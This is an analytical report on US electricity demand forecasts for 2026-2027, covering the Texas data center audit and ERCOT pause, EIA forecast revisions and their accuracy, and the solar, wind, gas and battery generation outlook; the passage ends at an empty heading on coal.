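On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT to audit every data center that was seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid. Until they finish, no data center project can move forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each project has to disclose:

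- its tax breaks and other public assistance
- how much electricity it will use, and how much of that it will generate itself
- its water supply and cooling system
- what it is doing about noise, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owns and controls it

Projects that don't comply will be denied a connection.

ERCOT responded by pausing its connection process, Thornton and Warner (2026) told their law firm's clients in *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit*. The pause delayed Batch Zero, ERCOT's first attempt to study large projects together instead of one at a time, according to Walton (2026) in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*.

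Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* points out that the order did not affect data centers that were already running. They can keep adding servers up to the limit of their existing connections, so electricity use by Texas data centers can grow even during the pause.

Whether the pause covers projects that had approval but had not yet opened is less clear. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) quotes the governor's letter as requiring the audit before "any additional data centers are approved to move forward", which suggests that earlier approvals still stand. The press release uses the broader phrase "any data center project". The difference matters for 2027 because projects without approval in August 2026 were unlikely to use much electricity by the end of 2027 anyway, so the pause would reduce that year's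 demand mainly if it also held up approved projects.

### How long the pause lasts

The governor set no end date. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals before the order changed the timetable and added requirements. A week later, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT was aiming to finish by December. By mid-September the work had grown, and Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* that ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers.

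In November, Texas environmental regulators resumed the data center permit reviews that Abbott had also ordered them to pause, according to KXXV's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). An environmental permit doesn't connect a data center to the grid, and the pause on connections may still have been in force in early December, so headlines about permits "moving forward again" could mislead readers into thinking the whole pause was over.

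*Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) describes Abbott as the outgoing governor. His successor could therefore decide what happens to projects that fail the audit, or whether to extend the pause.

### What EIA's cut was worth

Eight days after the announcement, EIA cut its forecast of load growth in Texas in 2027 from 14% to 6%. These percentages match the ERCOT figures in EIA's July and August tables. In July, EIA forecast that ERCOT's load would rise from 503.8 billion kWh in 2026 to 572.6 billion in 2027. In August, it forecast a rise from 498.1 billion to 526.1 billion. The forecast for 2027 therefore fell by 46.5 billion kWh.

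Multiplying the eight-point difference in growth by ERCOT's load gives only about 40 billion kWh. This leaves out the 5.7 billion kWh that EIA also cut from its 2026 figure, which is the base for the 2027 growth.

A cut of 46.5 billion kWh equals 5.3 gigawatts running all year, or nearly three-quarters of the growth that EIA's November edition forecasts for the whole country in 2027. It is also uneven over the year:

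| ERCOT load in 2027 (billion kWh) | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July edition | 123.0 | 138.0 | 167.1 | 144.5 |
| August edition | 116.2 | 130.9 | 153.3 | 125.7 |
| Cut | 6.8 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Cut as constant power (gigawatts) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

This is odd for a pause that ERCOT expected to end in December 2026. If projects had only been delayed by the length of the audit, the shortfall would have widened more slowly once connections resumed. EIA's July edition forecast that fourth-quarter load would rise from 121.6 billion kWh in 2026 to 144.5 billion in 2027. The August forecast for the fourth quarter of 2027 is less than a fifth of the way from the first figure to the second, equivalent to a delay of about ten months.

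A five-month delay would have lowered the 2027 forecast by roughly 29 billion kWh. EIA may have expected a backlog after the audit or many rejected projects. It may also have used the occasion to lower a forecast that already looked too high.

There was good reason to allow for the pause, since EIA had already lowered its 2026 growth forecast for Texas before it began. In July 2025, EIA expected ERCOT's demand to grow by 14% in 2026. A year later, it expected growth of only 3% in 2026 and 14% in 2027. EIA also lowered its forecast for commercial sales in West South Central. In December 2025, it expected them to grow by 17% in 2026, according to Electrical Contractor's *U.S. electricity prices expected to rise further in 2026*. By August 2026, it expected 7%.

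A revised forecast for one grid can noticeably change the national forecast. In one month of 2025, EIA cut its forecast of 2026 US generation by 55 billion kWh, which Utility Dive attributed to lower expected growth in ERCOT.

The pause could still lead EIA to cut its forecast again. ERCOT officials said in August that the pause might affect their next long-term load forecast. EIA builds ERCOT's projections into its own forecast, so a lower ERCOT forecast would probably lower EIA's too.

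### Whether the cut reached the national total a month late

In August, EIA cut its forecast of ERCOT's load by 46.5 billion kWh but its forecast of national consumption in 2027 by only 8 billion. In September, it cut the national forecast by another 42 billion, to 4,349 billion kWh, as the Arizona Daily Star reported. Based on the regional tables, the national forecast most likely reflected the ERCOT cut a month late.

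| Sales in 2027 (billion kWh) | July edition | August edition | September edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| West South Central | 836.6 | 829.0 | 790 |
| Rest of the country | 3,422.0 | 3,421.9 | 3,421 |
| United States | 4,258.6 | 4,250.9 | 4,211 |

In August, EIA cut its forecast of ERCOT's load but left most of the corresponding sales in its forecast. By September, it had cut forecast sales in the West South Central region by about 47 billion kWh, almost the same as the August cut in load. The two cuts should not match exactly, because load includes electricity lost on the way to customers and West South Central is larger than ERCOT. Still, the sales forecast for the rest of the country hardly changed in either month.

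In August, EIA raised its 2027 load forecast for all ten of the other mainland regions, by a total of 43 billion kWh, without raising its sales forecast for them. The increases ranged from 0.6% in PJM to 1.5% in the Southeast and New England. If EIA had expected developers to move their Texas projects elsewhere, PJM's load forecast should have risen by a larger percentage than Florida's, but it rose by a smaller one. It seems more likely that the model had a national total based on sales and spread the electricity that Texas no longer needed across the other regions. If so, the model calculated sales before load in the August forecast, though EIA's documentation doesn't specify the order.

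EIA has not described the September cut as a correction, so its documents don't settle the matter. It might have cut the Texas forecast a second time after learning that the audit would run until December. But a second cut of 39 billion kWh would have left ERCOT's 2027 load at about 487 billion kWh, the same as in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with EIA's statement in September that West South Central would still lead the country in sales growth. ERCOT's load in the September regional table would show which explanation is right. A figure near 526 billion kWh would mean that EIA made one cut in two steps.

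If it did, the August and September reductions in the national forecast shouldn't be treated as separate signs of weaker demand, and the August load figures for regions outside Texas, including those for PJM in the table above, are probably a little too high for 2027. Without the extra 43 billion kWh, PJM and ERCOT would account for about two-thirds of the two-year growth in load instead of 57%.

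### Data centers and the industrial forecast

The September cut also affected industrial sales. In August, EIA expected industrial customers in West South Central to buy 24.5 billion kWh more in 2027 than in 2026, a rise of 9.2%. That was more than half of the 42 billion kWh increase it forecast for industrial customers nationwide. In September, EIA lowered the national increase to 27 billion kWh.

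If that drop was also in West South Central, industry accounts for about 15 of the 35 billion kWh that EIA cut from the region's growth in 2027. A pause on data centers gives factories no reason to use less electricity. EIA may expect utilities to class some large data centers in Texas as industrial customers, or it may have split the cut between the two sectors by a fixed rule. The first explanation would mean that data centers account for part of the puzzling industrial growth forecast for 2027.

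### Why connection requests overstate future demand

When Abbott ordered the audit, ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand it had ever served. Data centers accounted for about 90% of that, or 427 gigawatts, according to the Office of the Texas Governor.

If developers built all of these data centers and each used half of its connection capacity on average, the rate Smith and colleagues estimate, the centers would use about 1,870 billion kWh a year. That is 43% of forecast US electricity use in 2026 and nearly three times what all US data centers would use in 2030 under Smith and colleagues' central case.

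The individual requests are also very large. If the 400 or so data centers in ERCOT's survey accounted for all 427 gigawatts, the average project would need about a gigawatt, roughly the size of xAI's Colossus 2.

One reason requests run so far ahead of demand is that a company that wants one data center may apply in several places and build wherever it gets a connection first. Each application is real, but the same servers are counted several times. By asking about ownership, ERCOT could find duplicates within Texas, where one company may be behind several project names. This won't reveal whether the same company has also applied in Ohio or Virginia.

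Other requests come from developers who have land but no customer. A site with a grid connection is worth far more than one without, so developers can profit by applying first and looking for a tenant later. If applying costs little compared with the possible profit, it can be worthwhile even when the developer doesn't think the project is likely to succeed.

Serious projects can still take years. A data center needs transformers, servers and often new power lines, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. Developers also tend to request enough capacity for the finished campus, even if they plan to build it in stages. An accurate request for a gigawatt can therefore add very little load in 2027.

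EIA's forecasts already include only a small share of the connections that data centers have requested. Even in July, before the pause, EIA expected ERCOT's load to grow by 68.8 billion kWh in 2027, or 7.9 gigawatts of constant use. If data centers accounted for all of that growth, they would need about 16 gigawatts of connections, less than 4% of what they had requested. After EIA cut its forecast in August, the same calculation gives 6.4 gigawatts, or 1.5%.

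An audit that removed half of the requests would therefore be weak evidence about electricity use in 2027, which depends much more on whether the few projects closest to completion are delayed. ERCOT could reject 200 gigawatts of speculative proposals without changing EIA's forecast, but delaying a few nearly finished sites could lower it by several billion kWh.

### Local votes and restrictions

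The local votes against data centers on November 3, 2026 came two days before EIA completed its November forecast. They probably won't change national electricity use much by the end of 2027, because most large data centers that will open by then must already be under construction, and local restrictions mainly affect projects that still need permission.

The same is true of a September vote by the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, in PJM's territory, to pause new data center applications, which DCD reported. Some Texas municipalities have adopted their own moratoriums and been sued over them, according to Industry Insider, so some restrictions may not last.

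A data center with a 500-megawatt connection that opened in July 2027 and immediately used half of it would add roughly 1.1 billion kWh of demand that year. If local restrictions blocked ten of these, they would remove 11 billion kWh, about a sixth of the national growth forecast for 2027. But all ten would have to be almost ready to open and still lack local permission, which is unlikely. The votes are more likely to affect demand in 2028 and later. If EIA keeps to its usual schedule, the January 2027 edition of its forecast will be the first to cover 2028.

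## Checking how the forecast changed and how accurate past ones were

EIA changed its forecast of 2027 electricity demand almost every month in 2026, but November's forecast of 4,370 billion kWh is only 6 billion above January's. In between, the forecast ranged from 4,349 billion to 4,399 billion kWh. The growth EIA expected during 2027 changed much more, from 108 billion kWh in January to 137 billion in April and 64 billion in November.

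### The 2026 editions side by side

| Edition | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,198 | 4,256 | 4,364 | 58 | 108 | Reuters |
| February | 4,195 | 4,268 | 4,372 | 73 | 104 | Reuters |
| April | 4,195 | 4,244 | 4,381 | 49 | 137 | Reuters |
| May | 4,195 | 4,248 | 4,379 | 53 | 131 | Reuters |
| June | 4,195 | 4,271 | 4,397 | 76 | 126 | Reuters |
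| July | 4,195 | 4,269 | 4,399 | 74 | 130 | EIA |
| August | 4,195 | 4,268 | 4,391 | 73 | 123 | EIA |
| September | 4,195 | 4,270 | 4,349 | 75 | 79 | Press report |
| October | 4,195 | 4,288 | 4,356 | 93 | 68 | C-Level |
| November | 4,216 | 4,306 | 4,370 | 90 | 64 | 吳 |

(All figures are in billion kWh. The table leaves out March.)

Reuters reported the same totals for July as EIA's table, which is some reassurance about the months whose figures come from press reports. The growth rates that Facilities Dive gave for May and Enerdata for October also match.

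The totals are a better guide than rounded percentages, which can distort how much growth changes from year to year. In January, EIA described the growth as 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, which looks like a tripling, but the totals in the table give 1.4% and 2.5%.

### Comparing editions when the past changes

Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that EIA raised its forecast in November, by 18 billion kWh for 2026 and 14 billion for 2027. But EIA also raised its figure for 2025 by 21 billion, and a higher starting point lifts every later year. The change in the 2027 total has three parts:

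$$\Delta F_{2027} = \Delta H_{2025} + \Delta g_{2026} + \Delta g_{2027}$$

Here $F$ is the forecast total, $H$ is the historical figure for 2025, and each $g$ is the growth forecast for that year. From October to November, the changes in these terms were 14 = 21 − 3 − 4. The totals rose only because the historical figure for 2025 increased, as EIA slightly lowered its growth forecast for both years.

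This split assumes that whatever EIA had missed in 2025 carries through to later years at about the same size. Generation is a useful check, because EIA would need to forecast more of it if it expected more demand. Instead, between the October and November editions, EIA lowered its generation figures by 5 billion kWh for 2025, 6 billion for 2026 and 18 billion for 2027.

From September to November, EIA raised its 2027 total by 21 billion kWh, the same amount it added to its 2025 figure. Forecast growth over 2026 and 2027 combined therefore stayed at 154 billion kWh, but EIA moved 15 billion kWh of it from 2027 into 2026.

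The revision also changes the trend from slightly accelerating growth to slowing growth. Before it, consumption had grown by 84 billion kWh in 2025, and October's forecast was for growth of 93 billion in 2026. With the new figure, growth falls from 105 billion kWh in 2025 to 90 billion in 2026 and 64 billion in 2027. Weather adds noise to all three numbers, but they fit a headline about surging demand less well than the October numbers did.

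### Why EIA raised its figure for 2025

EIA doesn't mention the revision on its November electricity page. It most likely revised the figures because the final results of its annual survey of electricity sellers had arrived.

Until October, EIA's only figure for 2025 sales was a sample-based estimate of 4,058 billion kWh. EIA's *Historical State Data* (2026) lists October 7 as the date of the final 2025 results from the annual survey, Form EIA-861. That was one day after EIA published the October edition and four weeks before it completed the November one.

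The monthly data EIA released on October 23 fits this explanation, because it already implied higher sales for August 2025. A revision of the same proportion across all of 2025 would be 17 to 20 billion kWh, most of the 21 billion.

EIA could perhaps have made the change sooner, since it put out an early release of the survey on August 4. It kept the old total in the next three editions, so a new edition may not include everything EIA has already published.

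The revision seems to have been larger for businesses than for homes, and EIA's monthly sampling may explain why. If a small rural utility outside the sample connects a very large data center, EIA can easily miss that demand until the annual survey, though nobody has shown that this happened in 2025.

It can take a long time to learn how much commercial sales grew in a past year. In January 2026, EIA estimated that they had grown by 2.4% in 2025, or 35 billion kWh. EIA's first full-year data showed growth of 2.9%, or 42 billion kWh. Adding the share of the revision that probably belongs to commercial customers raises it to about 3.8%, or roughly 54 billion kWh.

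### How growth in 2027 halved

Reuters ran the same headline in April, May and June, about power use beating records in 2026 and 2027 "as AI use surges". EIA still forecast records for both years in November, so the headline would still have been true, but EIA had cut its forecast of 2027 growth by more than half since July.

The growth forecast for 2027 fell by 66 billion kWh between those two editions because EIA lowered its 2027 total by 29 billion and raised its 2026 total by 37 billion. Without the revision to historical data, the 2027 total would have fallen by about 50 billion and the 2026 total would have risen by about 16 billion. The 2027 cut is close to the amount EIA removed for Texas after the state paused new data center connections, and the hot summer is the obvious reason for the 2026 increase.

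EIA's generation forecast fell by even more. The July table implies growth of about 134 billion kWh in 2027, compared with 56 billion in the November edition.

| Growth in 2027 (billion kWh) | July edition | November edition (estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 16 | −8 | −24 |
| Commercial | 71 | 44 | −27 |
| Industrial | 42 | 29 | −13 |
| Direct use and transportation | 1 | 0 | −1 |
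| Total | 130 | 64 | −66 |

(The November column repeats the estimates made earlier from October's growth rates. The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Homes account for more than a third of the drop in forecast growth for 2027. EIA now expects them to use more electricity that year than it expected in July (about 1,538 billion kWh, up from 1,525 billion), and their growth turned negative only because 2026 use came out so high. Without homes, forecast growth fell from about 114 billion kWh to 73 billion, a cut of a little over a third. The halving of national growth therefore exaggerates how much EIA's view of business demand changed.

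EIA also lowered its forecast for commercial sales growth in 2026, even though its forecast of the national total for that year rose. In July, it expected commercial sales to grow by 57 billion kWh in 2026. The November edition implies about 52 billion. Over the two years together, forecast commercial growth fell from 128 billion kWh to about 96 billion. That is roughly back to the January level, since the growth rates in that edition imply about 100 billion, after considerably higher forecasts in the spring and summer.

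### When commercial use passes residential use

EIA's forecasts have differed on whether commercial customers would first buy more electricity than homes in 2026 or 2027. Most of the difference is due to the weather.

| Edition | Residential sales in 2026 | Commercial sales in 2026 | Commercial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,519 | about 1,521 | about 2 |
| February | 1,541 | 1,520 | −21 |
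| July | 1,508 | 1,550 | 42 |
| September | about 1,526 | about 1,542 | about 16 |
| October | about 1,539 | about 1,549 | about 10 |
| November | 1,546 | 1,557 | 11 |

(Figures are in billion kWh. Those marked "about" come from growth rates or from subtraction, and could be off by a couple of billion.)

In January, EIA's forecasts of residential and commercial electricity demand for 2026 were nearly equal. A month later, EIA forecast that residential demand would be clearly higher in 2026, which meant commercial demand would not overtake it until 2027. EIA had raised the residential forecast by 22 billion kWh and barely changed the commercial one.

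A cold snap probably explains that. The January edition assumed mild weather for the rest of the winter, and then winter storm Fern arrived. But homes bought 7 billion kWh less in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, and by April EIA had lowered its residential forecast to 1,520 billion kWh, almost back to its January level. The storm had apparently shifted the forecast date of the milestone by a year, but only for a few months.

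By July, EIA expected commercial customers to use considerably more electricity than residential customers in 2026. The summer heat then led EIA to raise its residential forecast by 38 billion kWh and cut the expected gap by three-quarters.

Sales data don't yet show whether commercial customers will buy more electricity than homes in 2026. From January through August, homes bought 1,060 billion kWh, 19 billion more than commercial customers did. Commercial customers usually catch up in the fall, when homes need little heating or cooling. In the last four months of 2025, they bought 27 billion kWh more than homes did, according to EIA's preliminary data, and they would need a margin of about 30 billion this year to match the November forecast. A cold December could still keep homes ahead for the year if they used 11 billion kWh more than EIA expects, or about 8% of what they used in December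 2025.

The commercial column is the most relevant to data centers. Its forecast rose by 37 billion kWh between February and November, although about 12 billion kWh of that probably comes from the revision to the 2025 figure.

### Testing the forecast from November 2025

The closest match for the current forecast is the one EIA published a year earlier, when 2026 was as far off as 2027 is now. EIA then expected electricity sales to grow by 2.4% in 2025 and 2.6% in 2026.

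Applied to 2024 sales of 3,975 billion kWh, those rates give 4,071 billion for 2025 and about 4,177 billion for 2026. EIA made the 2025 forecast with less than two months of the year left. It first looked 13 billion kWh too high, because preliminary data showed sales of 4,058 billion. After the revision, sales were probably about 4,079 billion, which would make the forecast 8 billion too low.

In November 2026, EIA forecast electricity sales of about 4,171 billion kWh for 2026, which was 6 billion kWh, or less than 0.2%, below its forecast from a year earlier.

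The forecasts for each sector were much worse.

| Growth in 2026 sales (billion kWh) | November 2025 edition (estimate) | November 2026 edition (estimate) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential and transportation | 4 | 29 | 25 too low |
| Commercial | 66 | 52 | 14 too high |
| Industrial | 36 | 12 | 24 too high |
| Total | 106 | 93 | 13 too high |

Some figures in the 2025 column are reconstructed. EIA forecast that commercial sales in West South Central would rise by 17% in 2026, or about 40 billion kWh. It described this as 61% of the nationwide growth in electricity sales, but 40 billion is only 38% of the total growth of 106 billion kWh. The 61% is correct if EIA meant growth in commercial sales, which would then be 66 billion kWh. The industrial figure comes from the same kind of calculation, and the figure for homes and transportation is the remainder.

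The errors add up to 63 billion kWh when overestimates and underestimates aren't allowed to cancel, nearly five times the error in the total. EIA expected businesses to drive almost all the growth, but their demand fell well short of the forecast, and a hot summer made up most of the difference. A similar forecast would have missed by more in an ordinary summer, because the above-normal heat alone added roughly 15 billion kWh.

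The 4,171 billion kWh figure is still a forecast. Sales through August came to 2,810 billion kWh, so sales in the last four months would have to reach about 1,361 billion to match it. That would be nearly 4% more than in the same months of 2025, after allowing for the revision. Sales grew between 1.5% and 2% in the first eight months, depending on whether the 2025 base includes the revision. EIA may also have raised its figures for early 2026, which would reduce the growth needed. If it hasn't, and sales grow by 2% for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about 4,146 billion kWh, up about 67 billion from 2025. The November 2025 forecast would then have been 39 billion too high.

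### The Texas surge that moved to the following year

Most of the error in EIA's November 2025 forecast of electricity sales to businesses came from the West South Central region, which EIA had expected to supply 66% of national sales growth in 2026. EIA noted that this expectation was consistent with ERCOT's forecasts of its own load.

| Growth in 2026 | November 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
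|---|---|---|
| West South Central, all sales | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| West South Central, commercial | 17% | 7.8% |
| West South Central, industrial | 11% | 2.3% |
| Rest of the country, all sales | about 1.1% | 1.5% |

These cuts came before the Texas pause. Total sales in the division fell 2.6% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. EIA had slightly underestimated growth everywhere else.

When the surge failed to appear, EIA pushed its forecast back to 2027. In January 2026 it expected commercial sales in West South Central to grow by 10 billion kWh that year, down from about 40 billion in the November 2025 edition, and by 33 billion in 2027. By July it had raised the 2027 figure to 36 billion. After the pause, it cut that figure to perhaps 13 billion.

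EIA has twice forecast an increase of more than 30 billion kWh in this division for the following year, and both times it later cut the forecast sharply. Late construction and slow grid connections would produce this pattern, and so would grid forecasts that count too many speculative projects. If EIA's first forecast for 2028 shows the surge again, this record is a good reason to discount it.

### A shorter test

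EIA completed its July edition on July 1, the first day of the third quarter, so its forecast for that quarter extended only three months ahead. An intense heatwave was beginning in the eastern states, and EIA warned that it might raise demand.

| Growth from the third quarter of 2025 | July forecast | October estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | 1.3% | 6% |
| Commercial | 4.9% | 5% |
| Total consumption | 3.1% | 4% |

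The commercial forecast was almost exactly right. The residential one was too low by about 21 billion kWh, all within a single quarter. Industry made up for part of this, since EIA had expected it to grow by 3.5% and the October percentages leave room for almost no industrial growth. (The 6% for homes may still come down.)

At this range, EIA seems to forecast commercial demand well, but neither it nor anyone else can forecast the weather. Further ahead, the weather is just as unpredictable, and large construction projects have much more time to fall behind schedule.

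### How large an error to expect in 2027

One old forecast is a case study and can't supply an average. To get one, a reader would take the November edition from each of many years, note the growth it forecast for the following year, and compare that with the growth in EIA's final data:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left| g_t^{\text{forecast}} - g_t^{\text{final}} \right|$$

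The final data matter here because the 2025 revision changed that year's growth by half a percentage point, a third of the 1.5% growth forecast for 2027. It also makes sense to calculate the average with and without 2020, because no forecaster in November 2019 could have allowed for the pandemic.

The sales figures alone provide a cruder benchmark. From 2017 to 2025, sales changed by an average of 33 billion kWh a year. Guessing that average every year would have produced a typical error of 81 billion kWh, which is more than all the growth EIA forecasts for 2027. EIA should do better than this because it has information about the economy and planned projects, but much of the variation came from weather, which EIA can't predict a year ahead either.

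Seven of the nine changes between consecutive rows in the table of 2026 editions moved the growth forecast for 2027 by 11 billion kWh or less. The other two were an increase of 33 billion kWh between February and April and a cut of 44 billion kWh in September. The forecast has been steady for two months, but given those two larger changes, it could still change abruptly.

A margin of 40 billion kWh either way seems reasonable for the 2027 forecast. It is close to the largest monthly change to the forecast in 2026 and to the larger of the two errors in the November 2025 forecast. The margin is a judgment based on very few cases, not a statistical confidence interval. With this margin, growth in 2027 would be between 24 and 104 billion kWh, or 0.6% to 2.4%.

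The forecasts could be too high or too low. Data centers have tended to connect later than EIA expected, at least in Texas, which makes forecasts too high. But if preliminary sales data are too low again, as they were in 2025, the final numbers for 2026 (due in October 2027) and for 2027 will be higher than the forecasts based on the preliminary data. An error of 40 billion kWh hardly matters to someone who needs the national total, because it is less than 1% of consumption, but it is nearly two-thirds of the growth.

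## Checking which power plants will meet the demand

EIA's November forecast implies that solar and wind generation will grow by more than total US generation between 2025 and 2027, while coal generation falls. The plants whose output grows most over a year are rarely the ones that produce more when a new customer connects, so the forecast doesn't show that a new data center runs on solar power.

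### The mix in shares and in kilowatt-hours

| Source | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Share in 2027 | 2025 (billion kWh) | 2027 (billion kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 40% | close to 40% | close to 40% | 1,710 | 1,780 | +70 |
| Nuclear | 18% | 18% | 18% | 770 | 800 | +30 |
| Coal | 17% | 16% | 15% | 730 | 670 | −60 |
| Wind | 11% | 11% | 12% | 470 | 530 | +60 |
| Solar | 7% | 8% | nearly 10% | 300 | 440 | +140 |

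The shares come from EIA's November electricity page, with a few gaps filled from the October edition. Each amount is the share multiplied by power-sector generation (about 4,275 billion kWh in 2025 and 4,443 billion kWh in 2027), rounded to the nearest 10 billion kWh.

Gas keeps a share of about 40% in all three years, but total generation grows. On these numbers, gas plants would generate about 70 billion kWh more in 2027 than in 2025, as much as eight gigawatts of capacity would produce running all year. A headline that calls gas "flat" because its share is steady could mislead readers about how much gas is burned.

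However, changes calculated from rounded shares can be far off, because one percentage point of 2027 generation is 44 billion kWh, more than a quarter of the two-year growth. For example, EIA's August edition, the latest one used here that has a full table of generation by fuel, forecasts that nuclear plants will add 12 billion kWh over the two years. The table above gives 30 billion kWh because nuclear's share rounds to 18% in both years, even though it falls from 18.4% to 17.8%.

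The rounded shares for 2027 also add up to almost 102%, using October's figures of 6% for hydropower and 1% for other sources. The gas share is the most likely to be overstated, since EIA wrote "close to 40%" in November but forecast 39% for 2027 in October.

### Checking solar and wind against capacity

Capacity gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on rounded shares. EIA expects 72 gigawatts of new solar and 20 gigawatts of new wind over 2026 and 2027. To turn gigawatts into a year's electricity, a reader needs the *capacity factor*, which is actual output divided by what a plant would generate if it ran at full power all year:

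$$\text{generation} = \text{capacity} \times 8.76 \times \text{capacity factor}$$

Solar capacity rose from 123 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 152 at the end of 2025, so it averaged about 137.5 gigawatts during 2025. Solar farms generated 294 billion kWh that year, which gives a capacity factor of 24%, or 2.13 billion kWh per gigawatt. The same calculation for wind gives 34%, or 2.98 billion kWh per gigawatt.

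At those rates, the new plants would generate about 154 billion kWh from solar and 60 billion kWh from wind in a full year. The total, 213 billion kWh (figures are rounded), is well above the forecast increase of 168 billion kWh in power-sector generation from 2025 to 2027.

Many of the new plants won't run for all of 2027, though. Averaging the capacity at the start and end of each year roughly accounts for this, and gives 433 billion kWh of solar in 2027. That is 9.8% of generation, which fits EIA's "nearly 10%". The September growth rates that Walton reported, 21% in 2026 and 18% in 2027, give slightly less, 419 billion kWh.

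The same approach can fill in the rest of the November forecast:

| Power-sector generation (billion kWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 294 | 357 | 433 | +140 |
| Wind | 464 | 490 | 519 | +55 |
| Natural gas | 1,702 | 1,766 | 1,750 | +48 |
| Coal | 733 | 681 | 647 | −86 |
| Nuclear | 785 | 791 | 797 | +12 |
| Hydropower and other | 298 | 306 | 297 | −1 |
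| Total | 4,275 | 4,390 | 4,443 | +168 |

(The 2025 column, apart from a negligible revision, is from the August edition. For later years, solar and wind come from capacity, coal follows EIA's November forecast of national coal consumption, and nuclear, hydropower and other sources repeat August's forecast. Gas is the remainder. Some sums are off by one because of rounding.)

The gas row includes the errors in all the other rows, so it could easily be off by 20 billion kWh. Gas's share of generation works out at 40.2% in 2026 and 39.4% in 2027.

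Delays are the main risk to the solar forecast, although EIA already allows for some of them. In July, S&P Global (2026) projected that the country would add 51.2 gigawatts of solar in 2026, about 20 gigawatts more than in EIA's November figures. Solar plants with 20 gigawatts of capacity generate about 43 billion kWh a year.

Plants that open during 2027 will also add to growth in 2028, when they run for a full year. On the same assumptions, solar and wind would generate 58 billion kWh more in 2028 than in 2027 even if no new plants opened in 2028. That is slightly more than the total growth in power-sector generation that EIA forecasts for 2027.

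### How much of the growth solar and wind cover

Solar and wind add 195 billion kWh over the two years in this estimate, or 116% of the growth in generation. That supports Utility Dive's headline, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables* (2026), which closely follows EIA's wording.

The percentage can exceed 100 because generators have to replace 86 billion kWh of lost coal generation as well as meet the 168 billion kWh of growth. Solar and wind supply about 76% of the total increase from growing sources, gas 19% and nuclear 5%. These shares are a fairer summary than 116% because they include the increase in gas generation.

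The percentage is also unstable from one edition to the next:

| Solar and wind growth as a share of total growth | 2026 | 2027 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August edition | 114% | 81% | 94% |
| November edition (estimate) | 78% | about 200% | 116% |

The forecasts for solar and wind hardly changed between August and November. Their expected combined increase went from 88 billion to 89 billion kWh for 2026 and from 98 billion to 106 billion kWh for 2027. Their share of growth changed because the hot summer raised generation in 2026 and the cut to expected demand lowered growth in 2027. A claim that renewables will meet "twice" the growth in 2027 would therefore mostly reflect the weather and the Texas pause.

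Data from the first half of 2026 show the same trends as the forecast. EIA estimated that power-sector generation was 37 billion kWh higher than a year earlier. Solar rose by 30 billion, wind by 15 billion, and hydropower and gas by about 12 billion each, while coal fell by 39 billion. However, EIA expected drought in the West to reduce hydropower in the second half.

### What batteries contribute

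Batteries make up more than a quarter of the new capacity, but they only store electricity that other plants have generated. Of the 86 gigawatts that developers planned to add in 2026, EIA counted 43.4 gigawatts of solar, 24 of batteries, 11.8 of wind and 6.3 of gas. Multiplying all 86 gigawatts by a typical capacity factor will therefore overestimate generation.

The line in EIA's August table that includes batteries falls from 0.6 billion kWh in 2025 to −4.3 billion in 2027 because of storage losses. If batteries lose 15% of the electricity they take in, which is on the high side of typical, 5 billion kWh of extra losses means they will take in about 33 billion kWh more in 2027 than in 2025.

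A battery's capacity is the maximum power it can deliver, which it can sustain only until its stored energy runs out. A 100-megawatt battery that stores four hours of output could supply a 100-megawatt data center from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. but not through the night. Batteries are valuable because they move electricity from hours when it is plentiful to hours when it is scarce.

US battery storage capacity reached 55.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, up 18.2 gigawatts in a year, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW* (2026), which uses EIA's monthly data. Texas had 19.1 gigawatts and California had 16.4. Owners planned to add 24.3 gigawatts by September 2027, including 6.0 gigawatts in December 2026.

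More developers are putting batteries at solar farms. EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026) reported that more than 16% of the solar capacity added in 2026 through September shared a site with a working battery, compared with 2% in 2017. Under developers' plans for 2027 and 2028, the share would exceed 30%. The operator of such a site can sell solar power immediately or store it to sell when the wholesale price is higher.

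Which power plants can meet demand depends partly on the time of day. On July 22, demand on the ERCOT grid in Texas peaked at a record 91,089 megawatts at 6 p.m., according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. The sun is still up in Texas at that hour in July, but solar output is already declining, and people keep their air conditioners on after dark. If all the batteries Texas had in September discharged at full power together, they could cover about a fifth of a peak that size until they ran out of charge.

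Batteries help much less with seasonal differences in solar output. In the August forecast for 2027, solar farms generate 134 billion kWh from July through September but only 80 billion from January through March. A data center uses nearly as much electricity in January as in July, and few of today's batteries could store summer electricity until winter at a reasonable cost. Wind helps because it is strongest in the cooler months, but dispatchable plants (which operators can turn up when they need more power) supply much of the rest. In January, EIA expected gas, coal and nuclear plants to still generate about 72% of the country's electricity in 2027, down from 75% in 2025, pv magazine reported.

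### Why coal plants generate less

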